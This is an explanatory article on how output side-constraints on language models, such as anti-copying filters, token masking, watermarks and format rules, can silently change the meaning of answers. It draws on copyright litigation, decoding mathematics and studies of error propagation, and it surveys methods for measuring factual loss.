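# How limits on a language model's wording change the meaning of what it says

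## What output side-constraints are and why developers impose them

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The companies that build and deploy these models usually restrict their wording in some way. They may forbid long quotations from newspapers, require a fixed data format or house style, or add a faint statistical pattern to the choice of words so that software can later recognise the text as machine-written. Each of these is an *output side-constraint*, a rule on the form of a model's output that applies in addition to the task of answering well. Such rules can also change meaning, because some facts can be expressed in only a few ways, and a rule may exclude those wordings.

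Text filters caused this kind of trouble long before language models. In 2000, subscribers to a mailing list on medieval history began to see "medireview" in place of "medieval" and traced the change to Yahoo's web-based e-mail. A message written in HTML, the markup language of web pages, can carry a small hostile program. To disarm such programs before they reached users, Yahoo's filter replaced certain programming terms with harmless words, changing "eval" to "review" and "expression" to "statement", according to Computerworld's *Yahoo reevaluates its mail filters*. Because of a programming mistake, it made these changes even inside longer words, so "medieval" became "medireview". CBS News' *Yahoo! Can Make You Seem Like Yo-Yo* reported that "evaluate" became "reviewuate" and that "mocha", which is also a JavaScript command, became "espresso".

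Yahoo admitted the practice only in July 2002, when InternetNews published *Yahoo E-mail Filter Under Scrutiny*. By then about 1,100 websites contained the new word. *Seven Words You Can't Say on Yahoo* cites one that had reprinted a New York Times book review with a remark about "medireview chronology".

"Medireview" looks wrong, but swaps that left good English behind were harder to catch. A report carried by the Interesting People mailing list pointed out that someone who wrote to a friend about "free expression" would seem to have written "free statement". Its writer thought that far more people would have noticed if Yahoo had starred out some letters instead. Yahoo eventually changed the filter to leave "medieval" alone and turn a free-standing "eval" into "_eval", which is ugly but lets the reader see that something has happened and work out the original word.

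### How a language model writes

Yahoo's filter edited text that a person had already finished. But a language model produces text step by step, and a rule can intervene at any step.

A language model generates text one *token* at a time, each a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model takes in the user's request, any instructions from the developer and whatever it has written so far, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Souverain (2025), in *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe*, writes the result as p(· | x, v₁, …, vₜ₋₁), where x is the prompt and the v's are the tokens already generated, called the *prefix*. The software picks one token, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again. Choosing tokens this way is called *decoding*.

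Software can pick the next token in several ways. Greedy choice always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called *temperature* controls how often it draws less probable tokens. The software divides every score by the temperature T before applying the softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Suppose the prefix is "The two kings met in" and the only possible next tokens are "Paris" at 0.6, "June" at 0.3 and "secret" at 0.1. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so "Paris" is more likely than before. At T = 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, so "secret" is about twice as likely as it was originally.

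The chosen word affects the rest of the sentence. If the model samples "June", the sentence becomes a statement about a date, and the place must come later or be left out, because ordinary decoding does not go back to revise earlier tokens. The probabilities measure how well a token fits the text before it, not whether the resulting statement is true, and a false continuation can fit very well.

A model's facts can come from its training, stored as numerical weights, or from documents that the software supplies with the question, which is called *retrieval-augmented generation*. Google's chatbot Gemini uses retrieval for current affairs. The system fetches web pages, often news articles, and puts them in the model's prompt. Both routes can lead to *regurgitation*, the word-for-word or nearly word-for-word reproduction of training data or supplied text. The trade publication PPC Land explains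 how they differ. If a passage appeared often enough in the training data, or in a distinctive enough form, the model can memorise it so strongly that the most probable token at every position reproduces the original. With retrieval, the model can copy the article from its prompt without having memorised it.

### Where a constraint can act

For example, a developer might forbid an answer about a news article from repeating ten consecutive words of that article. The developer can enforce this rule in four places in the system.

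The easiest way for a developer to limit copying from an article is to instruct the model to put things in its own words. The model mostly complies, but there is no guarantee. The developer can also restrict the choice of each token. If the last nine words match the article and the next token would complete a tenth, software sets that token's probability to zero, and the model has to continue with something else. This guarantees that the output follows the letter of the rule. Alternatively, the system can compare the finished text with the article and, if it finds a match, withhold the answer, ask for another or have the passage rewritten. GitHub's programming assistant Copilot checks its output at this stage and can suppress suggestions that match public code. Finally, the developer can train the model to avoid copying, for example by rewarding reworded answers, so that the habit is built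 into the weights and no filter is needed.

Souverain, who is concerned only with watermarks, divides the methods more finely, separating training from later edits to the weights, and adjusting the word probabilities from choosing a word. For meaning, the main difference is how much room the model has to adapt. A model given the rule in advance can build a whole sentence around it, but if the rule first applies at the tenth word, the first nine are already written. A check on the finished text can use the whole answer, but whatever rewrites the passage may have less information about the subject than the model that wrote it. Commercial products can also combine these methods, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell which one changed an answer.

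### Copyright and the pressure to reword

The strongest pressure against copying comes from the courts. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) counts more than a hundred pending lawsuits alleging that generative AI infringes copyright. Most challenge the use of protected works in training, and a growing number challenge the outputs.

Two federal judges in California held in 2025, in cases against Anthropic and Meta, that training language models on copyrighted works was fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. A Delaware court decided against the legal-research firm Ross Intelligence, mainly because Ross was building a substitute for the product it had copied. The Meta decision is relevant to rules on wording because, according to PPC Land, the court cited the company's effective output filters. That gives developers a good reason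 to install such filters.

In the largest open American case, The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. Both sides asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a full trial, on 4 September 2026. The judge had still not ruled by 2 November, when *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) described the case. Both sides have gathered evidence on how often the models regurgitate text. OpenAI's expert searched 20 million chat logs and found 24 verbatim outputs, or 0.00012%. *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (PayAuthors, 2026) reports that the company cited this figure again in its October brief. The publishers' experts then tried to provoke copying with more than 250 million prompts to non-public models and to configurations open only to programmers, and got partial regurgitation of fewer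 than 2.6% of the works at issue. Neither number establishes how much text the models have memorised. A low rate in ordinary chats could mean that a model has memorised little, or that it has memorised a lot and a good filter blocks the copied text.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has asked to file a brief that supports neither side. It accepts that training was probably fair use but argues that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. If the court agrees, developers will have to worry most about how a model words what it takes from the pages it fetches.

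European courts have split on whether a model contains copies of what it was trained on. The Munich Regional Court held in November 2025 that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs and that this counted as fixing the works in the models. In July 2026 the same chamber ruled against the music generator Suno, with a penalty of 250,000 euros per breach. The chamber likened the model to a compressed image or sound file (The Freelance, *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright*, 2026). The High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion, also in November 2025. As of September 2026 no appeal court had ruled on the point.

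Like Company v Google Ireland, the first case on generative AI to reach the EU's highest court, concerns answers more than training. A Hungarian web publisher complains that Gemini reused its articles. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion, which proposes a solution to the judges but does not bind them. The judgment is still to come. Szpunar advises that the publisher's right covers an article's specific form of expression but not its facts, according to a Spanish-language release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026). An answer may infringe if it reuses that form so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original, or if the chatbot accessed the article unlawfully, for example by bypassing a paywall. He would hold the provider liable where such use is inherent in its business model, or where it has not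 taken credible and effective countermeasures. In Szpunar's view, paraphrasing an article does not by itself prevent infringement, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*.

American law makes the same distinction between facts and expression. In the leading case, *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), Feist, a directory publisher, copied listings from the white pages of Rural, a telephone company that had refused to license them. The Supreme Court found no infringement because nobody can own facts such as names, towns and telephone numbers, and an alphabetical list of them lacks the minimal originality that copyright requires. Under the merger doctrine, American courts also withhold protection where an idea can be worded in only a few ways.

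A filter that compares strings of words cannot distinguish wording that the law protects from wording that anyone may repeat. Anyone may repeat a telephone number, the official name of a law or the dose on a medicine label, but the filter treats these like any other matching text. The rule can therefore be most restrictive for wording that the law leaves free, which often has no good substitute.

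The Hungarian case also shows that an answer can pass a test for copying and still be inaccurate. In July 2023 the publisher's site reported that a singer, Kozsó, wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When a user asked for a summary, Gemini described a special pool 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, but the article did not mention a pool. Szpunar thought that this example, the only one the publisher produced, probably did not infringe. Nothing suggests that an anti-copying rule caused the mistake, since chatbots of that period invented details freely without one.

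### Watermarks, formats and styles

Developers also have a legal reason to use watermarks. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect it as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but amendments that EU legislators agreed in May 2026 give systems already on the market by that starting date until 2 December 2026.

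The law does not prescribe one technique. Plain text is hard to label because a label attached to a file is lost when someone copies the words into another document. A *watermark* makes the model favour some tokens over others, so it is part of the wording and is copied with it. Souverain compared the existing methods with the Act's four standards and found that none yet met them all.

Rules on format mostly serve other software. A program that books flights needs the date in one field and the airport code in another, and a stray sentence before the opening bracket can make it fail. Rules on style serve readers, or a company's idea of its readers. They may require short answers for a phone screen, simple words for children, or no tables in text that a voice assistant will read aloud. Both kinds of rule can change what an answer means, even though they look harmless next to a copyright filter.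 A fifty-word limit can remove the qualification that made a statement true, and a form that accepts only "yes" or "no" prevents the model from answering "it depends".

### Fidelity, fluency and refusal

*Fluency* is how natural and well formed a text reads, whether or not it is true. *Fidelity* is agreement in meaning and fact between the output and its source, or between the output and what the model would have said without the constraint. "Reviewuate" is neither fluent nor faithful. "Free statement" is fluent but unfaithful, and modern language models tend to make this kind of error because they are trained to produce likely-sounding text. Readers cannot detect such errors from how the text reads. They need to compare it with the source or the unconstrained answer, and they usually have neither.

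The two standards of fidelity can also conflict. If the model's free answer is wrong and a constraint happens to steer the model to the right one, the constrained answer is more accurate but agrees less with the free answer.

An open refusal differs from a silent change in wording because the user can see it. A user who gets no answer, or a notice that the system has withheld a passage, knows that something is missing and can look elsewhere, but a user who gets a fluent sentence with a different date in it has no reason to look. A system that refuses whenever a filter fires may be of little use, but its refusals are easy to count.

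Many constraints do no damage because the model can say the same thing another way. For example, "The meeting has moved to Tuesday" can become "they will now meet on Tuesday". A dosage, a line of verse or the exact terms of a contract can be worded in far fewer ways, so the model may have to break the rule, leave the matter out or write something else that sounds right.

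## How forbidding one word changes the rest of an answer

Software usually forbids a word by *masking*, which means setting the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescaling the others so that they add up to one again. If the allowed tokens had a total probability of *a*, the software divides each of their probabilities by *a*. This keeps their proportions the same, so a token that was twice as likely as another is still twice as likely after masking.

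In an invented example, a model has written "The treaty was signed in", and the correct year is 1848. The model gives "1848" a probability of 0.92, "1849" 0.03, "the" 0.03, and all other tokens 0.02 in total. (Real models often split a year into several tokens, which the example ignores.) If a rule forbids "1848", the remaining probabilities, which total 0.08, are rescaled to add up to 1. "1849" and "the" each rise to 0.03/0.08 = 0.375, and the other tokens share 0.25. A model that samples its words would now give the wrong year 1849 more than one time in three, instead of about three times in a hundred, although it has the same information about the treaty as before.

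### What a mask costs

*KL divergence* measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If a token has probability p before masking and q after, the divergence of the masked distribution from the model's own is the average of log(q/p), weighted by q. Every allowed token has q = p/a, where a is the total original probability of the allowed tokens, so the average is log(1/a). Base-2 logarithms give the divergence in bits. In the treaty example it is log₂(1/0.08), or about 3.6 bits. Forbidding "the" at the same point would have produced a divergence of only 0.04 bits.

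*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) points out that no other way of enforcing the ban at that step stays closer to the model's own probabilities than masking. If a is the total probability the model gives to the allowed tokens, then any distribution r over those tokens diverges from the model by log(1/a) plus the divergence of r from the masked distribution, which is never negative. Over a whole text, the expected divergence under masking is the sum of the log(1/a) terms, averaged over the texts that masking produces.

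The size of this shift in probabilities, measured in bits, is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. If the forbidden word had been "large", with a probability of 0.92, and the alternatives had included "big" and "sizeable", the shift would again be 3.6 bits, but the reader would lose nothing. Now suppose the model is unsure of the year and gives "1848", the correct one, a probability of 0.5 and "1849" a probability of 0.4. Forbidding "1848" causes a shift of only 1 bit but raises the probability of "1849" to 0.8.

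### Which words have substitutes

Most ordinary words have near-synonyms that can replace them. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) tested this with the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using the five related words printed on a card. They gave 194 Italian cards to small open models. Without blocking, Google's Gemma 3 4B followed the rules on only 34% of the cards. When software blocked the forbidden words and their inflected forms during decoding, it followed the rules on more than 96%.

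Blocking words did not make the target harder to guess from the descriptions. When a second run of Gemma acted as the guesser, its ten most likely answers included the target for 17.0% of the descriptions written under one form of blocking, compared with 11.3% when the describing model was only told to avoid the words. But no guesser succeeded on more than about a quarter of the descriptions, so the test could easily miss a moderate loss of meaning.

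When a rule forbids a name, date or dose, the model may replace it with a wrong one. The likeliest alternatives to a date are usually other dates, all of them wrong, and "50 mg" fits a sentence about a medicine as smoothly as "5 mg" does. Correct alternatives often exist even for a date, such as "the year after 1847" for 1848, but people hardly ever write that, so a model trained on their writing gives it very little probability. Forbidding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. After "The drug is", the model could still write "unsafe", which keeps the intended meaning, but it could also write "safe".

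A technical term loses its meaning when its words are replaced with synonyms, because the whole term means something its separate words don't. Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021), in *Tortured phrases*, collected examples from published scientific papers, including "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence" and "flag to clamor" for "signal to noise". The statistical method called naive Bayes had become "credulous Bayes", even though "credulous" is a good synonym for "naive" in most sentences. Cabanac and colleagues suspected translation, rewriting or text-generating software of producing the phrases. Martel, Lentschat and Labbé (2024), in *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature*, attribute them to paraphrasing tools that people use to escape plagiarism detection, in effect following a self-imposed rule against copying.

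In *Decoding-Level Taboo*, Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026) ran a much harsher test, in which software blocked the model's first choice at the start of every word and forced it to take the next one. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B still correctly answered between 45% and 53% of the trivia questions it had previously got right, depending on the version. On a test of writing short programs, every model lost almost all of its correct answers, because a programming keyword such as "return" has no synonym. Multiple-choice scores fell towards the level of guessing because the software blocked the letter of the model's chosen answer.

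Results on school mathematics varied widely by model. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 12B kept 90% of its correct answers, while that of Llama 3.1 8B kept 16%. These figures are limited evidence about the effect of blocking numbers and dates. The software recognised the start of a word by a marker attached to the token, which can miss numerals, so many numbers may not have been blocked.

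### The margin of a fact over its rivals

How easily a constraint makes a model get a fact wrong depends on the *margin*, or how much more probable the right token is than the most probable wrong one. In the treaty example, the probabilities are 0.92 and 0.03, a ratio of about 31 to 1, or 4.9 bits. Kamijo and colleagues use a related quantity, "injected surprisal", for the gap between the model's first choice and the token it has to use instead, regardless of which is true.

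The right token's lead matters most when a rule shifts scores without forbidding anything, as many watermarks do. The right year is 31 times as probable as "1849", so if the software always picks the top token, the rule has to add about 3.4 (the natural logarithm of 31) to the score of "1849" before the wrong year wins. When the right token leads by only 0.45 to 0.40, adding 0.12 is enough. If a rule bans the right token, the answer depends on whether another correct wording is more probable than the most probable wrong one.

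A model can also divide the probability of one answer among several spellings. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question whose answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The first tokens of its accepted names had a total probability of 0.501, including 0.244 for "Saint", 0.131 for "C" and 0.115 for "St". The token "Mos", which begins a different answer, had a probability of 0.312. Always taking the top token therefore gives the wrong answer, although the model puts more probability on the right one.

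Banning a word makes this worse. Based on their numbers, forbidding "Saint" would leave the right answer with a total probability of 0.34 and raise "Mos" to 0.41. The model could still give the right answer using another spelling, but it would be less likely to do so than before.

Larger models may have less of this protection. Yeom and colleagues found that large models trained to follow instructions tend to put nearly all of an answer's probability on one spelling. That helps when the answer is right, but if a rule forbids that spelling, little probability remains on the answer's other spellings. They did not test bans, so the effect of a ban is an inference from their measurements.

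The effect of banning a word also depends on where in the answer the ban applies. Yeom and colleagues tracked 500 full-sentence answers from one model and found that the probability of the right answer was close to zero at every step except the one where the model committed to an answer. At that step, it averaged 0.92 in the correct responses and 0.77 in the wrong ones.

### Why masking differs from a fair choice among permitted texts

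Masking one step at a time generally changes the relative probabilities of the permitted texts, unlike rejection sampling, which lets the model write freely and then discards every text that breaks the rule.

*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows this with strings of three digits. The model picks 0 or 1 with equal probability at each step, and the rule is that exactly one digit must be 1. The model considers the three permitted strings, 100, 010 and 001, equally likely, so each should come out a third of the time. Masking blocks only digits that can't lead to a permitted string, so the first digit is still 0 or 1 with equal probability. A first digit of 1 forces the other two to be 0, so 100 comes out half the time, while 010 and 001 share the other half.

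At each step, masking divides the probability of each permitted word by a, the total probability of the words permitted at that step. The probability that masking produces a given permitted text is therefore the model's own probability for that text divided by the product of the a's along the way. A fair choice would divide every permitted text's probability by the same number, the total probability of all permitted texts, which is 3/8 here.

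| String | Model's own probability | Product of the a's | Result with masking | Fair share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1/8 | 1 × 1 × 1/2 = 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 010 | 1/8 | 1 × 1 × 1/2 = 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 100 | 1/8 | 1 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

So masking multiplies each text's fair probability by the total probability of all permitted texts divided by that text's own product of a's. The texts that gain are the ones where the mask removed the most probability. The effect can be much larger than in this example. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a five-digit version in which the rule permits 00000 and every string that starts with 1. Masking produces 00000 half the time, though its fair share is one in seventeen.

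Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) state in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* that the two procedures agree only when, at each step, every allowed token has the same chance of leading to a permitted ending if the model then writes freely. The three-digit case doesn't meet this condition, because a string that starts with 0 ends up permitted half the time and one that starts with 1 only a quarter of the time. They also measured the gap between the procedures for a real model writing short pieces of structured data, with between 3 and 24 permitted outputs. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap), the gap ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. It should usually be smaller for ordinary prose with a few forbidden words, because nearly every beginning can still lead to a permitted ending.

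A single badly placed ban can change the rest of an answer, as an example in *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows. A programmer wants a function that computes the rank of a matrix. The model's first choice, "matrix_rank", has a probability of 57.44% but no longer exists in the current version of the software library. The correct name, "linalg.matrix_rank", comes second with 19.21%. An unrelated function, "matrix_power", has 0.20%.

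The mask allows the model to begin with "matrix" because other valid names start that way, and the model does so with a probability of about 60%. After "matrix_", the token "rank" has a probability of 99.59%, but the mask removes it. The tokens still allowed share at most 0.41%, so rescaling multiplies the probability of each by more than 240. The unrelated function ends up at 57.70% and the correct one at 20.12%. If the model had chosen among the valid names in proportion to their original probabilities, the chance of starting with "matrix" would have been 0.55%.

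A rule against repeating ten consecutive words can cause the same problem, because it takes effect only after the model has written "the treaty was signed in". If the rule had affected the model's earlier choices, the model might have begun with "In 1848" and avoided the problem. Some decoding methods correct the reweighting, but they require more computation.

### How a substitute steers the sentences after it

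Once a mask has forced the model to misdate the treaty to "1849", that year stays in the prefix, and every later token depends on it. The model may go on to say that the treaty came a year after the revolutions of 1848, which fits the wrong date and is therefore also wrong. Nothing in the prefix shows that the mask forced the year. Watermarks also affect later text this way, because each choice they alter stays in the prefix.

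Models build on their own early mistakes. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions that the models often answered wrongly before offering an explanation. The explanations contained false claims, yet ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes, and GPT-4 87%, when asked about them separately. A mistake forced by a constraint also becomes part of the text the model continues from, though this study imposed no constraint.

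How often an error spreads depends on the task. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that Gemma 2 9B had solved correctly, altered one step of the written reasoning and made the model continue from there. The altered step led to a wrong final answer on 3.9% of school mathematics problems, 22.3% of multiple-choice knowledge questions and 40.9% of a set of harder reasoning problems. Among the knowledge questions, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

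These alterations were often blunter than anything a mask would produce, and some asserted a wrong answer outright. Even when the final answer was correct, the text could still contain an error. In 94.5% of the mathematics cases, the model continued as though the altered step were not there, leaving the false statement in the middle of the working.

Whether models notice such errors is less settled. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that models could recover within the same answer after researchers changed a number or phrase in a half-finished solution, for example from "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5". In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models failed to correct an average of 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they had the knowledge to catch. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this failure rate by 89.3%,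 which suggests that models can correct such errors but often don't.

A ban can also stop the model from correcting itself. If a rule forbids "1848" everywhere, the model cannot write "Wait, it was 1848." It can still write that correction if the rule forbids the year only after nine copied words.

### What can take the place of a forbidden word

The treaty sentence can end in seven ways once "1848" is off limits.

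| Outcome | In place of "signed in 1848" | Effect on meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic change | "signed in 1848", built from different tokens | None |
| True synonym | "signed in the year after 1847" | None |
| Vaguer statement | "signed in the late 1840s" | True, with less detail |
| Different fact | "signed in 1849" | False |
| Omission | "signed" | The date is missing |
| Broken text | "signed in the in the in the" | Lost, and visibly so |
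| Stopping | "signed in", followed by nothing | No answer |

The same visible word can consist of different tokens, so a model can change the tokens without changing the word. Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, asked open models to replace marked words in news articles. Some replacements had new tokens but looked identical on the page, as when "unbelievable" came back as "un", "bel" and "ievable". Such a replacement keeps the meaning, but a ban meant to prevent copying has failed.

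Vague wording or an omission does harm when the reader needs the missing detail. "The late 1840s" is adequate in a general history but useless to someone filling in a timeline, and "take a small dose" is dangerous advice to a reader who needs the exact amount. Leaving out "not" or "unless" is worse, because the remaining sentence makes a different claim.

Kamijo and colleagues blocked a word at every opportunity and examined 64 mathematics problems that Llama 3.1 8B had solved before the blocking but failed afterwards. In most of the failures, the model repeated itself endlessly or never reached an answer. Confident wrong answers were less common. A rule that intervenes only once or twice a page leaves the surrounding sentences intact, so its failures probably include fewer breakdowns and a larger share of wrong facts that read normally.

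A model does the most harm when it avoids the forbidden word by stating a different fact, because the reader can't tell from the text that anything has changed. If the model stops or openly refuses, the reader can at least see that something is missing.

Some word substitutions look wrong to a specialist but acceptable to everyone else. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) deliberately damaged technical definitions by swapping in related words. An ontology describes the terms in a domain of knowledge, but the altered definition made it a structure of "the relation used to describe a domain of aspects". Each new word is plausible on its own, but the sentence no longer defines an ontology.

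Software that checks the text may accept a wrongly changed term. In a case from *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), a language model checking a passage against its source detected that "machine learning" had become "device learning". It classed the change as "a minor typo" and marked the passage as correct.

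## How to measure whether the meaning survived

To measure how a constraint changes meaning, a tester has to compare the answers the model gives with and without it. A tester who checked only the constrained answers would blame the constraint for mistakes the model makes anyway, such as Gemini's invention of a pool for the Balaton dolphins.

### A paired test

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new filter damages answers about news articles. It collects 1,000 questions, each with a passage that contains the answer, and records the correct fact for each. It runs every question twice, once with the filter off and once with it on. It keeps the model, prompt, temperature and random seed (the number that fixes the software's random draws) the same. *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used this design to study watermarks. It marked an answer as wrong if the answer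 left out a required fact, changed a value or added a contradiction. A refusal also fails under that rule, so it makes sense to count refusals separately.

The company's results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Right with the filter | Wrong with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 855 | 45 |
| Wrong without it | 18 | 82 |

*Net factual loss* is the share of answers a constraint turns from right to wrong, minus the share it turns from wrong to right. Here it is 4.5% minus 1.8%, or 2.7 percentage points. This equals the fall in accuracy, from 90.0% to 87.3%, but this figure alone doesn't show how many answers changed. A filter that turned 45 right answers wrong and 45 wrong answers right would have a net loss of zero, even though 45 users would have received a wrong answer in place of a right one.

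Some of these changes happen by chance. Once the filter has altered one token, the same random draws apply to a different text, so the rest of the answer can change for better or worse. Running the unfiltered model twice with different seeds gives a rough estimate of how many answers switch between right and wrong without a filter. In one test by Ye and colleagues, a watermark turned 7.1% of answers from right to wrong and 3.5% from wrong to right, so about a third of these changes were improvements.

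The loss also needs a confidence interval, because another 1,000 questions would give a somewhat different figure. If *b* answers out of *n* go from right to wrong and *c* go from wrong to right, the standard error of the net loss is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n. With 45 and 18 changes in 1,000 pairs, that is 0.79 points. The 95% interval is the loss ±1.96 standard errors, or 1.2 to 4.2 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the loss. If the company had used one set of 1,000 questions with the filter and a different set without it, the same accuracies would have given an interval from −0.1 to 5.5 points, which includes zero. That interval is wider because the two sets could also differ in difficulty.

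The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but ten questions about one article are not, because the filter may affect them all in the same way. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, handled a similar problem with a bootstrap. They resampled whole groups of related answers, with replacement, 10,000 times and took the interval from the spread of the results.

Published intervals are worth checking against the formula. For the watermark with 7.1% and 3.5% of changes, 1,000 pairs should give an interval of about 1.6 to 5.6 points. Ye and colleagues report 3.1 to 3.9, which looks much too narrow. They also applied a rule against repeating any run of three tokens to both the watermarked text and the comparison text, so the test measured the effect of adding the watermark to that rule.

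### Checking the facts in an answer

The simplest check is to search the answer for the correct name or number, after software has made the formats uniform so that "12 May" matches "May 12". This is easy to run and unlikely to accept a similar-looking wrong value. But if the correct date is 1848, it would accept "the treaty was not signed in 1848" and reject "the late 1840s", which is true. It also doesn't work for descriptions such as "relatively minor", which Ye and colleagues had to label separately and check by hand on a sample.

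*Answer F1* gives an answer partial credit for the words it shares with a reference answer. Precision is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024) used it in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* to score answers to questions about news articles that the model was not allowed to reproduce.

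F1 can give a right answer and a wrong answer the same score. If the reference is "1848" and the model answers "in 1848", precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. If the reference is "signed in 1848" and the model answers "signed in 1849", two of the three words match and F1 is again 0.67. F1 also penalises rewording, which is a serious fault when the constraint being tested requires rewording. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) gives the example of "Donald Trump" and "the President of the United States Donald Trump". If every word is counted, the F1 between them is 0.4.

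For long answers, *FActScore* splits the text into short claims, checks each against retrieved text and reports the share that the text supports. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare anti-copying methods on biographies. The score doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. An answer with 15 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.75. If a constraint cuts it down to four safe claims, all supported, the score rises to 1 although the answer has lost 11 supported claims. Reporting the number of supported claims next to their share would show this loss.

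An *entailment check* uses a model to estimate whether one text follows from another. If the source says the treaty was signed in 1848, "signed in 1849" should fail. "The treaty was signed" passes even though it leaves out the date, so finding missing facts also requires checking whether the source follows from the new text. Word overlap can mislead these models. One that Durmus and colleagues tested gave an entailment score of 73% to a claim that inspectors had rated a hospital ward "inadequate", when the source sentence said only that staff were under "considerable pressure". Larger entailment models have since done better. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) reviews a comparison on 11 datasets in which large entailment models and question-based checks performed best, each catching errors the other missed.

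A question-based check turns the output into questions and answers them from the source. In an example from Durmus and colleagues, a summary stated that the footballers Dean Marney and Steven Reid could return for a match. Software hid Marney's name, generated a question asking who could return with Reid, and found the answer "Ross Wallace" in the source. The mismatch showed that the summary had swapped the name. In a sample of 100 such questions, the answering system behaved correctly on 78. This check also misses omissions, because the questions come from the output.

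### Why fluency scores mislead

*Perplexity* measures how predictable a text is to a language model. Software takes the probability the model gives to each token, averages the logarithms and converts the result back:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A text with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as hard to predict as a series of draws from four equally likely tokens. Developers use perplexity to measure fluency, and low values are supposed to be good.

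A wrong fact hardly affects a text's perplexity. If a text of 100 tokens has a perplexity of 2.84, replacing a correct date that had a probability of 0.5 with a wrong one at 0.03 raises the perplexity only to 2.92. If the wrong word is more predictable than the right one, the perplexity falls.

Ye and colleagues measured perplexity and net factual loss for a strong watermark. They then added DoLa and DeCoRe, two existing decoding methods meant to reduce invented facts. DoLa compares the predictions of a model's earlier and later layers, and DeCoRe works with the parts of the model that retrieve information from the supplied text.

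| Setting | Perplexity | Net factual loss |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 1.45 | 0 |
| Watermark | 12.98 | 12.9% |
| Watermark with DoLa | 2.84 | 9.6% |
| Watermark with DeCoRe | 6.74 | 3.2% |

DoLa removed nearly nine tenths of the added perplexity but only about a quarter of the factual loss. A developer who chose between DoLa and DeCoRe by perplexity would pick DoLa and end up with three times DeCoRe's factual loss.

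In one legal question from the same study, the supplied text named the case *Doe v. Smith*. The model answered correctly without a watermark but wrote "Doe v. Smithson" with one, and the wrong answer had the lower perplexity (3.31, against 4.17 for the correct one). The wrong answer was also shorter, which may account for part of the difference. Across all the tokens Ye and colleagues examined, right and wrong facts overlapped heavily in perplexity, so no cut-off would separate them.

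### Why embedding similarity misleads

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers. The cosine of the angle between two such lists is a measure of how similar the texts are, with 1 meaning the lists point in the same direction. Many developers use this score to check whether a rewrite has kept its meaning, but wording strongly affects it.

Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, paired each of 8,327 short texts with a near-copy containing one false detail and with a faithful rewrite in a different style. For a text about particles moving near a magnesium surface, for example, the near-copy changed "magnesium" to "beryllium". A small embedding model placed the false near-copy closer to the original in 99.58% of cases, with an average similarity of 0.99, compared with 0.83 for the faithful rewrite. The rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, which lowered their scores,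 and the test covered only one base model. Still, even after Adeola retrained the model specifically to place the faithful rewrite closer, it did so in only 29% of cases.

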